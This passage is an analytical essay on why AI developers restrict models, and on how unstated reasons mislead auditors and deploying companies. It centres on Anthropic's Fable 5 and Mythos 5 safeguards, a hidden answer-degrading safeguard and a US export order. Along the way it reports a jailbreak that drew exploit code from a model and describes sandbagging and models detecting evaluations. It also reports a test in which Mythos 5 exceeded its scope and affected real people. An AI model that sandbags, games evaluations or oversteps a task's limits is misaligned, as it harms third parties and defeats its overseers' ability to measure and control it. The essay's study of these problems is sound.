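The reasons for the biology and chemistry group are more mixed. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It now worried that well-resourced attackers might use the model for dangerous research, and it had evidence that the model could do real scientific work. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. In an exercise on protecting rice from an engineered fungus, two of three teams of general biologists with access to the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists.

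Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The restriction is therefore partly a precaution.

Anthropic said it blocked most questions about biology, including harmless ones, because it wanted to release the model quickly and a precise classifier would have taken longer to build. The hazard explains why there was a restriction at all, but neither the hazard nor the precaution explains why it was so broad. A doctor who wants help with a set of lab results can therefore expect a better classifier to solve her problem, whereas a virologist may need Anthropic's approval however good the classifier becomes.

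Anthropic's two-sentence explanation of the distillation classifier combines concerns about competition, geopolitics and safety. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic wrote that it had found large-scale attempts to do this "to train competing models in authoritarian countries", and that others might release the copies without appropriate safeguards. A reader cannot tell from this whether Anthropic would also block a careful company in a democratic country for doing the same.

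### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic described a further safeguard only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the software for a model's initial training or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but the blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording.

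Under the original design, Fable 5 would answer such a request itself, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or making a small set of changes to the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

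In the launch post, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever another model answered. The promise was literally true, since no other model answered the requests about AI development. But a customer who read only the post would have thought that every new safeguard was visible. Anthropic corrected the post on launch day to credit a partner company for some biological data, but it has not added a fourth area to the list.

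Researchers noticed the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the protests and, on 10 June, Anthropic's decision to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas.

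Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas Anthropic thought it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and ship it sooner. This explains the secrecy, but not why Anthropic wanted to limit help with AI development. In the notice, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced (thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), Anthropic also conceded, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

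Mowshowitz thought the hidden design did more damage than a broader, visible one would have. Anyone who works on machine learning and gets an odd answer might suspect sabotage, including the great majority whom the safeguard never affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that friends of the writer who did safety research could not tell whether their work counted as frontier development, and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

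### Safety, competition or both?

In the system card, Anthropic gave two reasons for the safeguard, and both remained after the revision. First, it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Second, it said that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms of service, and that a technical safeguard would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

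The concern about careless developers is a precaution, while the ban on competing models looks like a business choice. The two lead to different decisions about particular users, although they could be parts of a single argument in which safety is the motive and the contract only gives Anthropic the right to act. If a rival laboratory could prove that its safeguards were as strong as Anthropic's, the precaution would give Anthropic little reason to withhold help, but the ban would still apply in full. If a university wanted to train a very powerful model, publish the weights and sell nothing, it might hardly compete with Anthropic, yet it could create the danger that the company describes.

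The safeguard's narrow scope is some evidence for the safety motive. It covers only frontier language models, whereas Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, prohibit developing competing products, including training "any" AI models. A company that mainly wanted to suppress competition could have blocked much more. However, frontier developers are also Anthropic's most serious commercial rivals, so the narrow scope fits a business motive almost as well.

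Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised a stronger objection. He argued that Anthropic would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it for such research. This objection holds against the concern in Anthropic's system card about the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic's own research adds to that pace. It fails against the narrower concern about developers with weak safeguards, if one accepts Anthropic's view of its own safeguards. The launch post also gives AI researchers no way to gain an exemption by showing that they are careful, although Anthropic planned trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

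Anthropic's name for the hidden safeguards varies. The system card still calls them "competitive use safeguards" in the heading above a discussion of whether they caused the model distress. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since an engineer may have named the project after the clause in the contract.

The documentation for software developers matters more, because they consult it when a request fails. In the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the category "frontier_llm" covers requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. The entry does not mention safety, whereas the entries for "cyber" and "bio" explain those categories by the harm a request could enable. Readers will therefore think the AI-development safeguard is a business choice if they read only the documentation, and mainly a precaution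 if they read only the system card.

There is also little evidence for the precaution. In the original section 1.5, Anthropic justified the safeguard partly by "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The revised section omits this phrase, although the changelog describes the revision as an update to how the safeguard behaves. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is well below its human engineers and has not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress.

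Anthropic considered Fable 5 capable enough to be worth keeping from rivals but not capable enough to cross its own threshold for dangerous AI research. Mowshowitz saw a tension between these judgements, but they are compatible, because the threshold is very high and a model could help a rival long before reaching it. Anthropic did not say how much help it thought Fable 5 would give, though, and readers need to know that to judge whether the precaution is reasonable.

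Some critics accepted most of the launch and objected only to this safeguard. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the cybersecurity and biology classifiers intellectually consistent. He saw the hidden safeguard as a way to entrench Anthropic's lead under the name of safety, and asked why the company had not used a visible classifier there too. When Anthropic did so two days later, he praised the quick change but said that it did not fully restore trust. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If Ball is right about the effect, mixing the reasons hurt Anthropic beyond this one safeguard. People who suspect a commercial motive here have grounds to look for one in the company's warnings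 about cyberattacks and biology, which have much better evidence behind them.

Mowshowitz defended the aim. He thought that the motive might be mixed, "a little from column A, a little from column B", and that a company may legitimately refuse to let people use its product to build competitors. He also noted that users who disliked Fable 5's safeguards could keep using Opus 4.8. An unrestricted Fable 5 was never on offer, so the realistic alternative to the restricted version was no Fable 5.

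Both of Anthropic's reasons were probably real. It had a commercial interest in the ban on competing models, and it had discussed the danger of speeding up careless developers in a risk report four months before the launch. Neither the card nor the documentation includes a condition for lifting the restriction.

### The export control order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all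 customers the same day.

For foreign customers, the reason type was simply a legal requirement, which Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. American customers lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A working nationality check would have let Americans continue while the order was still in force, so their lifting condition was different from the one for customers in France or India.

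The government's own reason was much harder to find. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, likewise reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and imposed them "until further notice".

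Lutnick did cite legal authorities, but they do not match the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of them concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order covered every foreign national, and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would enable. The essay also casts doubt on whether letting someone send questions to a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights or the code.

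Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that the concern was a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak exposed only what an attacker could already get from other models.

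The government may still have had a reasonable worry. A minor bypass found within days of the launch might have meant that worse ones would follow, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. The government might also have had evidence it did not share. Outsiders could not assess any of this without knowing what the concern was.

On 18 June Representative Sam Liccardo and three House colleagues asked Lutnick to explain the order. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) in effect requested a rationale record. They asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it, the criteria for ending it and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, because the answer would have shown whether the restriction was really about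 Fable 5.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

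It is not clear what persuaded him. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to share information about serious jailbreaks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the 26 June letter refers both to safeguards against "diversion risks" and to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Another developer in the same position should fix its jailbreak if the classifier persuaded him, but open negotiations if the promises did.

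The history between Anthropic and the government makes the second possibility more plausible. The government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. According to Wingrove and Metz, however, officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.

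In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a fuller government account in testimony to a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the centre's main worry was probably not the old safeguards alone, and Kessler did not say what it was.

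The order also led to a restriction that outlasted it. Anthropic's new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and the company maintains that the behaviour the classifier was trained to stop was "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Anthropic probably added it mainly to end the export controls. In a few years, an engineer who doesn't know this history could easily assume that the classifier guards against a serious danger, and keep it for that reason.

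### How the restrictions changed

Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85% in testing, so that users could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and ordinary coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

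The post separates the reasons better than the launch material did. Anthropic blocks some requests because the same knowledge could help to cure a disease or to cause one. It blocks others only as a safety margin, because the classifier cannot yet distinguish them from dangerous requests. Improving the classifier reduces the number of requests in the second group, while professional researchers will need trusted access for those in the first. Anyone whose request falls back can work out roughly which group it belongs to and what would have to change for it to be allowed.

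The other classifiers have changed with less explanation. The November documentation has no "distillation" category. The closest is "reasoning_extraction", which covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Lambert had suggested that such reasoning is especially useful for copying a model, so this category may be the old restriction in a new form, but the documentation gives no reason for it. Anthropic now charges customers for refused requests in this category and in the biology and frontier AI development categories, even when the model produced no output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it has measured few false positives in these categories.

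The table lists the restrictions that applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with the classifier that Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned. The reason types are again inferred.

| Restriction | Stated reason | Reason type | Where stated | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for selected partners only | The model could help attackers | Demonstrated hazard | Launch post | A broader trusted-access programme |
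| Cybersecurity classifiers | The model can find and exploit vulnerabilities | Demonstrated hazard | Launch post | None for the core; fewer false positives as the classifiers improve |
| Biology and chemistry classifiers | Possible help with weapons; a quick launch required broad coverage | Demonstrated hazard, precaution, business choice | Launch post and system card | Better classifiers for harmless questions, narrowed in August; trusted access for research |
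| Distillation classifier | Copies could spread without safeguards; rivals in authoritarian countries | Precaution, business choice | Launch post | None |
| Weaker answers on frontier AI development, without notice | Careless developers could speed up; the terms already bar competing models | Precaution, business choice | System card, section 1.5 | None; replaced within days after protests |
| Visible fallback on frontier AI development | The same two reasons; only the terms in the API documentation | Precaution, business choice | Revised system card; API documentation | None |
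| Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days | To detect new attacks and reduce false positives | Precaution | Launch post | None |
| No place in subscription plans after 22 June | High and unpredictable demand | Business choice | Launch post | Sufficient capacity |
| No access for foreign nationals | National security, without details | Legal requirement for Anthropic; the government's own reason is unclear | Commerce Department letter of 12 June | None in the letter; lifted on 30 June |
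| No access for American customers | Anthropic could not verify nationality | Legal requirement, applied more widely than the order demanded | Anthropic's post of 30 June | A nationality check, or the end of the order |
| Extra cybersecurity classifier, from 1 July | To block the technique in Amazon's report | Precaution, and probably a means of ending the export controls | Anthropic's post of 30 June | None; Anthropic plans to make it more precise |

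## How can a missing reason mislead an auditor?

An auditor who doesn't know why a developer restricted a use has to guess what to test. If the guess is wrong, even a careful test can leave the auditor confident in a false conclusion. The most serious mistake is to conclude that a model is incapable of a task that it only refuses to do.

### One restriction, several audits

Suppose a developer's only published restriction on a model is "Not for planning chemical syntheses". An auditor has to decide whether the restriction is justified and whether it works.

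If the reason for the restriction is a capability weakness, the auditor should give the model a few hundred target compounds and ask chemists how many of the proposed routes would work. If 90% would, the developer can probably drop the restriction. But if the reason is a demonstrated hazard, because the model planned routes to nerve agents in earlier tests, the same 90% is a warning, and the auditor should try to get past the safeguard instead. She might reword requests, claim false credentials or split a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps, and record how much effort it takes to get a usable route.

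Neither test helps if the developer is obeying a law on controlled chemicals. The auditor should read the law and check where it applies. The law may cover only a short list of compounds, in which case the rest of the restriction needs another reason.

If the restriction is a precaution, the developer has in effect promised to find out more. The auditor should check that somebody is running the missing study and has a budget and a date for the results. If the developer has been planning the study for two years, it has probably lost interest or kept the restriction for some other reason.

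A safety auditor can mostly ignore a restriction made for business reasons, unless the developer also presents it as a safeguard. The developer may drop a restriction that protects sales of a separate chemistry product when a large customer makes a good offer. The best evidence about an ethical commitment is whether the developer has granted exceptions to customers who pay well.

An audit has a limited budget, whether the developer commissions it or a law such as Illinois's requires it. An auditor who doesn't know the reason for a restriction must either run all these checks or guess which to run.

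### "Cannot" and "will not"

Auditors often measure dangerous abilities by giving a model hazardous tasks and counting how many it completes. Developers train models to refuse such tasks, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it refused the tasks.

Suppose a model receives 100 hazardous tasks. It refuses 60, tries the other 40, and solves 30 of those. Its overall score is 30%, but it solves 75% of the tasks it tries.

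Neither figure measures the model's true ability. The 30% counts every refusal as a failure, while the 75% assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the others. If the model could solve a share *p* of the 60 refused tasks, and did its best on the other 40, its true ability is 30 + 60*p* tasks out of 100.

| Share of the refused tasks the model could solve | Tasks it could solve out of 100 |
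|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| One fifth | 42 |
| One third | 50 |
| Three quarters | 75 |
| All | 90 |

The refused tasks may be harder or easier than the others. A model might refuse the most dangerous tasks, and if those are also the hardest, 75% is too high. Or it might refuse anything that names a well-known pathogen, including easy textbook questions, and then 75% may be too low.

This uncertainty can lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. If the developer's rules require stronger protections once a model can solve half the tasks, an auditor who reports 30% will conclude that the model is well below the threshold. But the model would reach the threshold if it could solve 20 of the 60 tasks it refused. If it can, anyone who gets around the refusals will have a much more dangerous model than the audit described.

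### Testing without the refusals

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If this version solved 66 of the 100 tasks, the auditor would learn that refusals had hidden more than half of the model's ability. Developers must also switch off any classifiers, since these can block requests that the model would have answered.

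Anthropic separated the two questions in its June 2026 system card. It tested Mythos 5 without the new safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability, and Fable 5 with them to show what ordinary users would get. Its judgement about well-resourced biological attackers, for example, concerned "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5". Anthropic also used a helpful-only version to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

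The choice of version mattered a lot for cybersecurity. Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on the cyber tests because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. An auditor who tested only Fable 5 and didn't know about the fallback would have mistaken Opus 4.8's ability for Fable 5's.

Ordinary users made a similar mistake. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned to sale in July. Within a day, an outside benchmarking group showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

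Anthropic made this easier to see in September, when it published scores for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in a single table. The two again share the same weights. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the programming test Terminal-Bench, and a footnote attributed the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards. A reader can therefore tell that the safeguards lowered the score and that the underlying model is no weaker.

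According to the same post, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A classifier that sends a risky request to another model protects users only as well as that model resists the attack, so the auditor has to test both the classifier and the fallback model.

Testing a less restricted model also carries risks. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had turned off the general-release cyber safeguards and given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The safeguards might not have prevented this, since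 Anthropic designed them mainly against human misuse. The incident still shows why auditors who test a model's raw ability need to isolate it, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default.

Even a good helpful-only test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. A better prompt or an extra tool may reveal more, and the model may behave differently because it detects the test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often detects when it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made Apollo's test results less informative.

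### Weaker work without a refusal

An auditor can see and count refusals, but sandbagging may leave no visible sign because the model appears to try the task but does it badly.

Suppose a model can plan a particular synthesis but gives a route with a faulty step, without warning, because the request looks suspicious. An auditor who sees only the faulty route will probably record that the model is weak at planning the synthesis.

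The developer might then relax its safeguards because the risk seems low. A user who presents the same request as ordinary pharmaceutical work could get a working route. An open refusal would have been safer, because the auditor would have known that the model might have the ability.

Underperformance of this kind makes the calculation above invalid, because the model may have been able to solve the ten tasks it tried and failed. Its true ability could then be anywhere from 30 to 100 tasks. Anthropic's original hidden safeguard on Fable 5 would have created the same problem. Anyone who measured the model's skill at developing frontier AI on launch day might have recorded a weakness that Anthropic had deliberately introduced.

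An auditor can look for this behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only its stated purpose. If the model does much better under one description than another, skill alone doesn't explain the difference. However, she needs some idea of which purposes matter, and a rationale record would help her choose which ones to test.

The auditor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found the reasoning text of Mythos 5 somewhat harder to interpret than that of its earlier models, and Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than its predecessors.

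### Why safety cases must separate inability from restraint

The difference matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe enough to release. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given purpose and setting. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review how developers have adapted this method to AI. They divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them, and they distinguish claims about a system's capabilities from claims about its constraints.

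"The model cannot plan the synthesis of a nerve agent" is a claim of inability. To support it, a developer needs to show that the model fails even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed, using a helpful-only version, good tools and perhaps extra training. If the claim is true, it holds even if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak. It becomes false if a later version of the model is more capable, or if someone discovers a better way to use the current one.

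"Users cannot get the model to plan the synthesis of a nerve agent" is a claim about the model's safeguards, and it could be true even if the model is fully capable of planning the synthesis. The evidence should come from attacks on the safeguards, including how long testers tried, which methods they used and how often the classifiers missed a dangerous request. The claim can suddenly become false if someone publishes a jailbreak. Thieves who copy the weights can run the model without the classifiers, and the developer's own staff may switch off a safeguard for a trusted customer.

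For cyberattacks, Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable 5 relies on restraint. For novel biological weapons, it relies partly on inability and partly on the classifiers.

Such a combination is reasonable, and Lee and colleagues expect real safety cases to mix types of claim. But each part can make up for the other's failure only if their evidence is independent. Suppose the developer in the worked example cites the 30% score as evidence that the model is incapable, and the model's refusals as a second layer of protection. The refusals produced much of the low score, so the developer has counted one safeguard twice, and a single jailbreak could defeat both parts of the argument.

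### Can an outsider work out the reason from a refusal?

Some auditors can ask the developer or read confidential evidence, as the evaluator METR did when it saw material that Anthropic had redacted for the public. Others have only the model's answers, which are often poor evidence of why it refused.

*Cannot or Should Not* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to classify refusals by their reasons, with 16 categories under two headings. The "should not" heading included illegality, privacy, dangerous information and sexual or offensive content. The "cannot" heading included missing skills, missing information and requests for output the model couldn't produce, such as an image from a text-only model.

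The team collected 8,650 examples, more than half of them from a public archive of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested labels for each example, and one of eight people checked them. Four people then labelled 501 of the examples independently, without seeing the suggestions.

The four people who labeled the refusals agreed moderately with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, each person's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61. All four chose the same category in only 27% of cases, and about one refusal in ten received at least four different labels.

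The team's best classifier chose the majority's category 52% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Mistral Large, the best general-purpose language model they tried, did about as well. Some newer models were no help because they often refused to classify the refusals.

These results probably understate how well people can tell "cannot" from "should not". The 52% is for choosing the exact category, and many of the confusions were between categories under the same heading, such as breaking the law and infringing copyright. Von Recum and colleagues also chose the 501 examples to be unusually varied, so typical refusals may be easier to classify.

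Still, the causes of disagreement matter for auditors today. Models often refused in one short sentence without giving a reason, so people had to infer it from the request. The wording could also mislead them. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for tips on shoplifting and the model replies, "I can't help with that", although it is plainly refusing rather than unable to help. Some refusals had two good reasons, as when a user asked a text-only model for a graphic image. The team considered a separate category for ethics but dropped it because refusals so often cited ethics alongside another reason.

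Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only the reason that the model's answer suggests, which may not be the developer's reason for training it to refuse.

### How researchers guessed why websites block visitors

Internet researchers have faced a similar problem with websites that block visitors from certain countries. The web server often returns the code 403, "Forbidden", which does not indicate whether the site's owner is obeying sanctions, preventing fraud or avoiding customers it can't serve.

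McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *403 Forbidden*, tested 10,000 of the most popular websites from thousands of locations in 177 countries, then extended the study to a sample from the top million. They focused on block pages from large companies that deliver websites for their owners, such as Cloudflare. These pages let them distinguish an owner's decision to block a country from automatic defences against abuse and from government censorship.

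The researchers found blocking in nearly every country, with the highest rates in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia. Financial sites were especially likely to block visitors from these countries, so the researchers thought American sanctions were the likely cause. Data from Cloudflare confirmed their measurements of the blocking, but the link to sanctions remained an inference. That inference is good for a bank that blocks Iran but weaker for one that blocks Russia, which faced only targeted sanctions at the time. The bank might have been more worried about fraud.

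Smaller studies show that finding the reason for a block can depend on what the owner chooses to reveal. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) examined 85,421 web addresses hosted by Cloudflare. When a 403 response mentioned Cloudflare's error code 1009, the researchers could tell that the owner had blocked the visitor's country, but not why. The security company SonicWall did give a reason, telling visitors that its content was unavailable "due to GDPR", the EU's data protection law.

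Comparing countries can help an auditor infer why a site blocks some of them, but the reason may remain unclear. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) found that the American kitchenware shop Williams-Sonoma and the Russian site Pikabu blocked all of the study's African test locations and no others. The shop might have wanted to avoid fraud or might not have delivered to Africa. Neither explanation obviously fits both sites, and the pattern of blocking cannot show why either site did it.

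Since 2016, website owners have been able to give a legal reason with a separate code, 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". *ICLab* (2019), a study of internet censorship, found 23 websites using it when tested from locations in 21 countries. Two more sites returned the code in Russia without any explanation. The study also found six web addresses that still used the general 403 code for what appeared to be legal blocks. Such a code helps outsiders only if the people who impose restrictions use it consistently.

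AI auditors have an advantage over these researchers because developers can automatically attach the reason to each refusal. Anthropic does this with the codes it returns for blocked requests, which an auditor can use to tell those requests from failed attempts. The codes don't cover refusals that come from the model's own training.

### Why did the UK institute not test Mythos 5.1?

A missing reason can also mislead people about the audit itself. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

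In its announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access, but it did not explain why British testers were excluded. The British government gave no reason either, and said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

Outsiders could therefore suppose that Anthropic had feared an embarrassing result, run out of time or followed a request from Washington. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said the company had declined to submit the model, and reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The word "declined" suggests that the decision was Anthropic's own.

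A different explanation appeared about three weeks after the launch. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official also gave Politico the simpler justification that the developers were American and the White House had treated all new frontier models this way.

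The official's remark contains no safety reason, since a developer's nationality doesn't make its model more dangerous. The aim of securing American systems is a precaution, and it implies that the restriction should be lifted once the American review is complete. The policy was said to cover every new model, but Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. That fits the policy only if American officials had already reviewed Astra.

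The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but this is uncertain because Anthropic declined to comment. As reported, the request was not a legal requirement, but a company that had lost the use of its best models to an export control order in June might reasonably have treated it as one.

The institute could still have examined Fable 5.1, which was on general sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. But in areas such as cybersecurity, a test of Fable 5.1 would have shown much more about how well the safeguards worked than about what the model could do without them.

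In October the Trump administration withdrew the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report did not explain whether officials had finished securing American systems or had decided that the precaution was unnecessary, so a developer could not tell whether to expect the same request for its next model.

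## How can a missing reason mislead a company that builds on the model?

Like an auditor, a company that doesn't know why a restriction exists has to guess, but the company then builds a product on its guess. It may avoid a harmless use, drop a protection that the law still requires, or use the model for a job nobody has tested it for.

### Three ways to guess wrong

Suppose a company that makes hospital software reads "Not for medical advice" in a developer's policy, with no reason given. It abandons a tool that would have rewritten discharge letters in plain language, with a doctor approving each letter before the patient saw it. If the developer was worried about patients acting on an unchecked diagnosis, the tool didn't pose that risk. Patients keep receiving letters they can't follow, and they don't complain because they don't know a clearer letter was possible.

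Developers sometimes try to prevent this kind of overcaution. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic clarified in its November 2026 policy that the prohibitions do not exclude any industry as a whole. A firearms maker, for example, can presumably use Claude for payroll.

Suppose a lender in Germany has staff review every loan application that a model recommends rejecting, because the developer's policy requires it. The developer then releases a much more accurate model and removes the requirement. The lender ends the reviews, assuming they were only meant to catch the old model's errors. But EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions on matters such as credit. The law has no exception for accurate software, so the lender may still owe its applicants a human decision unless another exception applies.

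Lifting a restriction without giving the reason can also mislead a deployer. Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its model to monitor factory alarms because it can't promise that its servers will stay up. It then buys more servers and lifts the restriction without explanation. A chemical plant concludes that the model has passed a test of reading alarms, though the developer never ran one, and takes its operator off the night shift. OpenAI warned against a similar inference in its October 2025 usage policy, where it wrote that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

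### OpenAI's clause on professional advice

That policy, which took effect on 29 October 2025, contained the clause on tailored professional advice. By early November several news outlets had reported that ChatGPT would no longer give legal or medical advice.

The outlets also gave different reasons for the change. The Post Millennial wrote that OpenAI wanted to stop ChatGPT from giving risky advice. BusinessDay attributed the change mainly to concerns about liability and regulatory compliance. A clinic that read the first report would have doubted the model's answers, while one that read the second might have trusted them and worried about legal risk.

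ChatGPT had not changed. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, wrote that "this is not a new change to our terms" (Fact Crescendo, *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice*, 2025). A copy of OpenAI's policy page printed on 3 October already contains the clause, so it had been public for at least three weeks before the headlines. OpenAI's January 2024 policy had a similar rule, but in the part for companies building on its models. The October version merged the rules for all its products into one set, so a rule for builders appeared in a document addressed to everyone, which probably caused much of the confusion.

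The correction didn't reach everybody. On 18 December 2025, the law firm KJK published *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained*, whose full title still said that OpenAI "Bans Personalized Professional Advice". Another firm, Baker Donelson, correctly told businesses that the tools would keep working as before. A deployer could have asked ChatGPT about a rash and seen within a minute whether it still gave such advice. But the answer would have shown only what the model does, and the deployer also needed to know what its own product was allowed to do.

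The wording of the clause suggests a legal reason. Legislators and professional regulators decide whether advice requires a licence, regardless of how accurate a model is. Lawyers mostly attributed the clause to concern about liability, which would make it a business choice. Baker Donelson thought the revision was essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a similar view, that OpenAI was shifting responsibility to its users, and reports that the company did not answer a question about its intent.

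Lawyers may be inclined to explain a restriction by liability, but OpenAI's later products make it less likely that the reason was simply a weakness in the model's capabilities. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps, although OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI would probably not have invited patients to connect their test results if it thought its model was too unreliable to discuss them.

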